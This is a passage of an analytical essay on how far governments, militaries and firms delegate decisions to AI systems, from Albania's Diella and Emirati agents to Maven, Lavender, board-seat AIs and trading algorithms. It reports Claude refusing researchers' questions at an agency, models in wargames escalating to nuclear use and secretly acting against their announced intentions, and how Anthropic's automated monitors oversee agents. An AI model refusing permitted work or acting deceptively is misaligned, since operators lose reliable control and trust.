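The losing bidders may be better placed to find an error. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama announces a second AI system for procurement and says that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. This change is valuable because a company that has lost a large contract has a strong reason to read every page, and usually has the staff to do it. A person on benefits who receives a wrong debt notice often has neither the money nor the records to fight it.

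Diella does have a record as a helper on the government's website. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* gives the avatar's own tally since January 2025 as over 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents with an official electronic seal. These figures show that people use it, but not whether it has reduced corruption, which was the reason for its promotion.

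The government has other figures that could serve as a baseline. Rama said that contracts negotiated directly with a firm, without a published notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. Diella, the AI minister, had no part in awarding tenders, so it didn't cause the fall. If the new system takes over, it will have little room to improve the 2.4% figure. Neither figure would show whether several firms bidding for a tender had agreed on the winner beforehand.

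AI may have had more effect on Albania's laws than on its tenders. Albania wants to join the EU, so it must align its laws with the EU's, which took earlier candidates many years. Rama told the Paris forum that AI had greatly sped this up, and added that the EU, not Albania, decides the rules. The work suits AI well because the EU has already settled the political questions. But a law with a mistranslated duty or a missing exception would still bind people once parliament had passed it.

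### An AI adviser to the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a less dramatic title and a wider range of work. In June 2025, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Dubai Media Office reported that the system would analyse decisions in real time. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* says the system has since joined the boards. In September 2026 the cabinet launched another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which analyses the policies and legislation the cabinet considers, according to Dubai Media Office.

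This is a regular adviser, the second grade, so the ministers can disregard its analysis. But a minister with 40 items on the agenda may read the analysis instead of the file, and then the system's choice of what to mention matters a great deal. Measuring its real authority would require comparing the cabinet's decisions with the advice, which outsiders can't do while deliberations are confidential.

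The Emirati government is also building an AI system to help write laws, and aims to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. Suppose a law takes ten months, four of them for research and drafting. Even if AI did that work instantly, the law would take six months, a saving of 40%. To save 70%, the government would also have to shorten the time people have to examine the draft and object to it. This is easier in the Emirates than in most democracies, because the Emirati national assembly is mainly advisory.

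Officials insist that people will keep control. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that authority "must always remain firmly human", according to *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) by the state news agency WAM. A white paper from her office gives AI the role of an assistant, according to Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*. On 20 November 2026, Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) quoted Al Hammadi as saying that the government was still developing the system.

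### Emirati agents in public services

The government has gone furthest in routine services. In April 2026 it set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to *agentic AI*, systems that carry out a series of steps themselves rather than only answering questions. Sheikh Mohammed said they would be able to do this without human intervention.

Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said the target came from a review of all government services, in which officials judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. They ruled out the other 30% because they thought a mistake there would be too serious. If the target applies to services alone, the government would have to automate about 71% of those it considers suitable. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* adds that every federal agent must connect to a central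 system that logs its actions, and that both people and AI systems audit the logs. Al Olama said the institution that deployed an agent is responsible if the agent harms somebody.

He also drew what he called a red line at decisions that affect a person's livelihood, but it is hard to say where that line falls. In July 2026, the emirate of Ajman announced the country's first renewal of a trade licence by agentic AI. A shopkeeper who can't renew her licence has to close, so the service directly affects her livelihood. An agent that only grants renewals and refers every problem to a person does her little harm, though it might renew the licence of a shop that should have closed. An agent that could refuse renewals would cross the line. The government has also launched an assistant for tax audits, and the Dutch case shows that merely choosing whom to examine can do serious damage.

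Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, automatically renews some licences and medical appointments before the customer asks. These are delegated decisions, the fourth grade, but in most of them nearly everybody wants the same answer. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's services platform has 3.8 million users and processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from sorting a form to approving it.

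Counts of automated services need similar care. Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 use the same framework for matching payments to accounts, so they are closer to one substantial change than to 13, though they may save customers a lot of trouble. WAM's figures cover users, requests and services, but not wrong decisions or successful complaints. Al Olama says the government judges its programme by people's quality of life, but any improvement will be hard to attribute to AI.

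The programme was still expanding in late November. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, in Gulf News, describes a plan to train more than 80,000 federal employees, and Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 partners had joined. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments adopt technology slowly. The Emirates are a partial counterexample, because they have few elections, courts or opposition parties to slow a programme that the rulers want. But officials still began with renewals and payments and kept AI away from the 30% of services they considered most dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

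### American rules and medical claims

The United States has no AI minister, but federal agencies use AI in work that affects more people than any Emirati service. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. Officials consult Gemini at will and may throw away its drafts. The law also usually requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down a rule that lacks good reasons.

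Those checks work best when agencies produce rules at a pace that people can follow. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a team set up to cut government spending had built an AI tool to find regulations to abolish, aiming to eliminate about half of the total. At the housing department, the tool had gone through more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or roughly 100 each working day. To keep up, ten lawyers would each have to judge ten sections a day. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had made errors.

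Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial called WISeR in six states on 1 January 2026, due to last six years. In traditional Medicare, doctors seldom need approval before they treat a patient. Under WISeR, private companies use AI to check in advance whether certain treatments are justified, including some nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and knee operations. A doctor can skip this step, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

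A computer can't refuse treatment without a qualified clinician's decision. This rule protects the patient, who suffers most from a wrong refusal. However, the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, which, in the earlier model's terms, biases the adviser towards refusing. The clinician who checks the AI works for the same company. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, which should reduce this bias but not remove it.

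Patients and doctors can resubmit a request or appeal, but experience elsewhere suggests that few will. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that they appealed only about 12% of refusals by private Medicare plans in 2023 and won about 82% of those appeals, so roughly one refusal in ten was reversed. The unappealed refusals were probably justified more often than the appealed ones, but nobody knows how much more often. These plans aren't part of WISeR, and people made many of their refusals. But their figures show that a right to appeal can leave most decisions untouched, including wrong ones.

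Federal agencies also have general rules for what the White House budget office calls *high-impact* AI. Its April 2025 memorandum applies the term to systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. An agency must test such a system, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. "Principal basis" causes the same difficulty as the European court's "draws strongly". An agency can escape the rules by calling the output one factor among several, even if its officials almost always follow that output.

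The table sorts the main cases by the grade of power each system has had in practice.

| Grade | Case | What the system may decide | Who can overturn it | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | American rule-drafting | Nothing | Officials, then courts | Drafted at least one rule |
| Tool | Diella | No tenders | The government | Answered questions and helped to issue documents |
| Adviser | Emirati cabinet system | Nothing | Ministers | Analysed proposals |
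| Adviser | Dutch risk model | Whom an official checks | Officials, who didn't know its reasons | Sent families' applications for checking |
| Default | Robodebt | How much a person owes | The debtor, with payslips | Raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts |
| Delegated decision | Emirati renewals | Whether to renew routine licences | The institution in charge | Renewed licences |

No system in the table holds an office or resources in its own name. The grades don't follow intellect either. Robodebt's formula was the least intelligent of the six systems and had one of the highest grades, while a modern language model that helps to write a national regulation has the lowest. A system with a low grade can still have more effect than one with a high grade, since one regulation can matter more than a thousand licences. But officials seem to have chosen the grade mainly by how routine the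 task looked and how much money automation would save.

### Candidates that aren't people

A few campaigners have tried to get an AI system elected. In 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, entered the race for mayor and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make every decision. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector, meaning a person entitled to vote, could stand. Miller ran as the candidate himself and lost in the primary. OpenAI, whose model VIC used, cut off his access for breaking its rules on campaigning.

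In Britain's general election that year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with an avatar called AI Steve, which talked to voters and collected their views on policy. He promised to vote in parliament as they wished. The ballot paper carried his own name, and he won 179 votes. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which drew its programme from an AI trained on small parties' texts, failed to collect the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed for the 2022 election.

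In all these places, the law stops an AI system from running for office but does little to stop a human candidate from promising to obey one. If Miller had won, he would have held formal authority over the city, and VIC would have had as much real authority as he allowed. No court could have made him or Endacott keep their promises. So voters could in principle put an AI system in charge without changing the constitution, but only for as long as the person in office chose to obey it.

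One practical reason to require that an office-holder be a person is that a person can be punished. When Rama announced Diella, the Albanian opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the virtual minister made a mistake or helped a fraud. Nobody can imprison a program, and switching it off deters it only if it cares about being switched off. The Albanian decree and the Emirati rule both make a person or an institution responsible. That works for a single bad contract, but less well if the person responsible runs the government, because he may also influence who investigates.

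### Would the public accept it?

Voters haven't shown much interest in AI candidates, but some surveys suggest more sympathy for the idea. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour, though views ranged from 66% in favour in Spain to 69% against in Britain. Outside Europe, about 75% of the Chinese respondents were in favour and about 60% of the Americans were against.

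The question combined two proposals, and the first, having fewer politicians, is popular on its own in many countries. It also concerned an imaginary algorithm, which respondents could assume was as honest and competent as they liked. Albanians had a real one to consider, and El País found a good deal of distrust among them, much of it directed at the people behind the system.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans wanted AI to play at least a small part in looking for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted it to play no part in deciding how to govern the country. Governments have made a similar distinction. The Dutch case suggests that it is less safe than it sounds, because a search for fraud can seem like a technical job and still target the wrong families.

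In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich separated distrust of AI from distrust of politicians by changing only who decides. They told 572 people in Germany that the EU's budget would be set by politicians alone, as it is now, by an AI system alone, or by politicians using an AI system's proposals. People considered the AI system alone the least legitimate. They saw politicians alone as the most open to citizens' influence, but judged the procedure and results about as good when politicians used the AI system's proposals.

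The study described a decision to people, who might react differently to a real one that cut their own region's funding. Still, if its results hold more widely, governments would meet strong resistance to an AI minister and much less to an AI adviser whose proposals a human minister signs.

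## What armed forces have handed over

Armed forces have stronger reasons than ministries both to delegate decisions to machines and to leave them to people. A wrong decision can kill people or start a war, but so can a late one, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A government that keeps human review also has no legal authority to make a rival army do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption doesn't cover military AI. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares accidents with civilian AI to accidents at nuclear power stations. A country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the harm itself, so countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power. They accept that this comparison fails for military AI. The AI Futures Project, which treats the military as one of its three key adopters, notes that the US Defense Department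 signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. But a contract shows only that an army wants AI, and its officers may still make every decision.

### From sensor to strike

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. AI has a different role in each.

| Step | What it involves | What AI does |
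|---|---|---|
| Find | Noticing a possible target | Scans drone video and satellite images |
| Fix and track | Locating the target and following it | Combines data from several sensors |
| Target | Deciding whether to attack, in what order and with which weapon | Ranks targets and suggests weapons, usually for an officer to approve |
| Engage | Attacking | Fires some defensive weapons by itself |
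| Assess | Checking the result | Compares images from before and after |

Armed forces gave computers the power to fire decades ago. Once sailors switch it on, the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a further order. Sailors couldn't approve each burst in time. The delegated decision is narrow, since the gun fires only at things approaching the ship at speed.

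Keeping a person involved doesn't always prevent mistakes when decisions must be made quickly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British and an American jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews were allowed to overrule the system but had very little time to work out that it was wrong.

Intellect matters more in the steps leading up to a strike. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sensors and lets staff move a target from detection to strike. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for that month's American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that people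 checked Maven's suggestions. The command also tested AI recommendations on the order of attack and the choice of weapon, which were often worse than what people proposed.

Speed seems to have been Maven's main attraction. One officer told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. Yet Maven recognised tanks correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Those figures are old by AI standards, and current models may do much better, but they show that an army was willing to use a system less accurate than its soldiers because it was faster.

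Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that an American unit of about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Even if all 20 people did nothing but accept or reject targets, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

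### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender in Gaza. The officers said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". By the officers' account, an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

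The army replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts disagree more about how much authority the system had than about what the software does, because a database that combines sources can also produce a list of names. Outsiders can't check the anonymous officers' claims, and the army had an obvious interest in denying them.

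If the officers are right, the speed of the checks was partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each check had taken an hour, 100 officers would have needed about 46 eight-hour days. An army at war could probably find 100 officers, but the bombing would have been slower.

The officers also said that an early check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said the army had permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, while the army said it assessed the likely harm of each strike separately. As in the Dutch benefits scandal, the damage from a wrong score depended heavily on a rule that people, not a program, had chosen.

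### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits these weapons, but senior officials must review and approve most of them before development and again before use. The department can waive this review in an urgent case, and defensive weapons like Phalanx are exempt from it.

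"Appropriate" sets no minimum, and American officials have called it a flexible term. Some flexibility makes sense because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But a commander who considers 20 seconds appropriate could claim to have followed the directive. A program like Maven also does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each target, however quickly.

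Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar.

These promises are hard to verify, because no inspector can see how a president reaches a decision. They also cover only the final decision. A president warned of an attack may have just minutes to respond, and an AI system could already have assessed the warning and drawn up the options. The president would have full formal authority but could hardly check the system's work before using it.

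### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the AI supplier Anthropic tried to set its own limits. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military was soon using its model Claude on classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says that American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

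Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so a promise to stay within the law would have let the Pentagon decide how much power Claude got.

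In February, Anthropic refused to drop its limits. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two laws to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon could then bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down because she found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The law behind that designation concerns the danger that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*,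 the law behind this one covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malice.

The majority relied partly on what Claude had done. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had stopped claiming the company could manipulate the military's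 version of Claude after delivery. But the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The Pentagon's concern is like the minister's problem with her flood adviser, except that a commander in battle has little time to find out how far the AI's aims differ from his own. An AI's tendency to refuse orders could also help prevent a coup, but a company may hesitate to build AI soldiers that reject illegal orders if its biggest customer can treat a possible refusal as a security risk. The ruling gives the buyer strong leverage in any argument about which orders the AI should obey, though it doesn't forbid building AI soldiers that refuse illegal ones.

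The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude, which its staff had come to rely on. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says American forces used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The department gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months from the designation, to end all its work with the company.

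On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are slim grounds for a forecast. On the same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

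### Language models in simulated crises

No government has said it wants a language model to command its nuclear weapons, but researchers have put models in charge of simulated ones, partly because the same models may advise real officials. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a simulated accident made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

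At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. The scenarios also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, testing the model only without deadlines would have made it seem far more cautious than it was.

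The game's rules probably account for part of the violence. In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, while escalating killed no real people. Payne also had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier wargame about a crisis between America and China in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts.

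Jensen and colleagues, who asked single questions, found that models chose nuclear weapons much less often. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats to use them were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

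The two results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two leaders made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include one. The remaining difference could come from the rules, the models, or each side's reaction to the other. A system that rarely chooses a nuclear strike in a single answer can still be dangerous if an army consults it repeatedly during a crisis.

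The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Averaged across models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. The study used multiple-choice questions that left out options such as conditional negotiation, and it had no human answers for comparison. People might also answer inconsistently if asked five times, but a general who asks an AI system once can't tell from one answer that a second request might have produced the opposite advice.

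A model's military advice can depend on the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the strike was unnecessary for victory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent told the models to win and didn't mention civilians, so the rates are weak evidence of what a model would advise a real government. But a defence ministry that tests a model in one language can't assume that an ally will get the same advice in another.

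## What companies and markets have handed over

Companies can experiment with AI more freely than armies or ministries can, and what they hand over varies a great deal. Suppose a bakery uses an AI system to order flour. If the owner picks the supplier and quantity, and the system only writes the email, it has done some work. If the system makes those choices, it has made a business decision. If it pays from an account the owner can't close, it controls money. A company that says it uses AI could mean any of these, but usually means the first.

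### Work

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that about 18% answered yes between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms' plans implied a rise to 22% within six months. The share then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

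Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. The Census Bureau found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the overall share using AI from 18% to 32%. But 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. Shortly before the change, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the staff-weighted share at 11% and falling. Firms can't have tripled their use in a few weeks, so most of the jump to 32% must come from the new wording.

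Estimates of AI use also depend on who is asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with the 41% of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Managers may not know about their employees' use, or may not count it. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (ANI, 2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI by August 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Most of the users paid nothing or less than $100 a month.

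*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their firm was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller firms stayed at 22%. For any given business function, at most 12% of all respondents said their firm was scaling agents there.

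Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, although 80% said it made them more productive. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, where 69% of the firms used AI but 89% had seen no effect on productivity in three years.

These results could support scepticism about the value of intellect, but they would look much the same if AI could improve many decisions and companies seldom let it. McKinsey's survey gives some support to the second explanation. Among the 6% of companies that reported large gains from AI, nearly three quarters had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. However, the group contains only 92 respondents, who judged their own success, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns.

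The same companies were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. This suggests that companies don't get ahead by dropping human review altogether, though such rules also determine which outputs can be used unchecked.

Firms appear to be starting to consult AI about decisions. Among small businesses surveyed by Goldman Sachs that used AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Half of McKinsey's respondents said AI helped them make better decisions. In both cases, a person could still ignore the AI's answer.

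### The AI laboratories

AI laboratories have gone further than other companies. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", doing large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

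To get these figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 groups and subgroups. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If Claude models tend to overrate AI's contribution, both steps would have the same bias.

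Anthropic's earlier evidence on this subject was weaker. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. An index based on work records avoids some of these problems, but outsiders haven't reproduced it. Anthropic plans to give the outside evaluators it promised in September access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

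Even if the 26% is accurate, it mostly measures work, because whoever writes the high-level prompt has chosen the task. But an agent that carries out a week's research from one sentence makes many smaller choices, and nobody can supervise all of them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any time in August, and automated monitors checked every action. They blocked roughly 21,000 of the billion or so decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. They also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw the 50 or so most worrying. Engineers presumably also looked at their own agents' results, but people see very little of what the agents do.

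A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is much faster than anything in the Census figures. It supports the AI Futures Project's claim that the usual causes of delay hardly apply to laboratories, but it doesn't show that laboratories have given up choosing what to research. In one future that Anthropic describes, people still set the direction while AI does most of the development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 100,000. It would have handed over nearly all its work, and the 100 people would be more powerful than before.

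### An AI on the board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appears to have given an AI system a seat on its board. The government elected the system, called SKAI, in September 2025, and it attended its first meeting that October. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, and says it analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that it can vote on strategic and financial matters.

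SKAI's vote can change very little. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, so SKAI sits with seven people. If all seven vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI's vote affects the result only when they split four to three and it joins the three to make a tie. If a tie means that a proposal fails, SKAI can block proposals but can't pass one that most of the people oppose. If the chair, Kazakhstan's prime minister, has a casting vote, SKAI changes the result only when it agrees with him. The government is also the fund's only shareholder and chooses the board, so it could remove a member whose votes it disliked.

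SKAI may not legally be a director. The law firm Unicase points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to sit on a board. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets the fund's shareholder elect the board, but Unicase argues that this law determines only who elects directors, not who is eligible to be one. The fund seems unsure how to classify SKAI. It told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, yet its list of four independent directors doesn't include SKAI.

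Unicase advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part. Few people could bring such a case, since the law allows it only for shareholders and for directors who were absent or voted against the decision. A more practical problem is that SKAI can't open its own papers or sign a ballot, so people do both for it. Whoever chooses which documents SKAI sees may have more influence over its vote than the other board members realise.

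International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, an observer seat on its board. The system has no vote, but it follows the discussion and offers analysis and proposals before directors decide. If it changes two directors' minds, it has more effect on the decision than it would by casting one vote.

Directors who consult chatbots privately may be giving AI more influence than either appointment does, though nobody knows how many board votes this has changed. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom* describes a Nasdaq study in which only 8% of directors and executives said their board used an approved AI tool, while by some accounts about two thirds of directors used AI for board work.

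The law in most places would hold those directors responsible. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, also requires directors to be natural persons. Mondaq's *The Board Director's Playbook* says that AI may help a director prepare there but may not replace the director's judgement. British directors must exercise independent judgement too, and Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) advises boards to keep the final decision, including a veto, over how their companies use AI. A director who always votes as a chatbot suggests would probably break these rules, but that would be hard to prove.

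### Automated trading

Financial firms let computers make decisions about large sums long before they had chatbots. Firms have to delegate decisions to programs that trade within milliseconds, because the price would move before a person could approve each trade.

The best-known failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report that year by the two main American market regulators, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would then sell 900. If other traders quickly resold those contracts to one another and pushed the volume up to 30,000, it would sell 2,700 in the next minute, although nobody new wanted to buy.

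During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, high-speed trading firms exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% from the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. American prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure, and people still disagree about how much of the crash was caused by a mutual fund's automated selling program.

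The fall in futures stopped after the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. Regulators extended the idea to individual shares in June 2010, with a rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with moving price bands. Since 2013, the whole American stock market has paused if it falls by 7% in a day, with further limits at 13% and 20%. The market hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020.

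Circuit breakers also have faults. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. Circuit breakers also protect the market better than they protect the owner of a trading program. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

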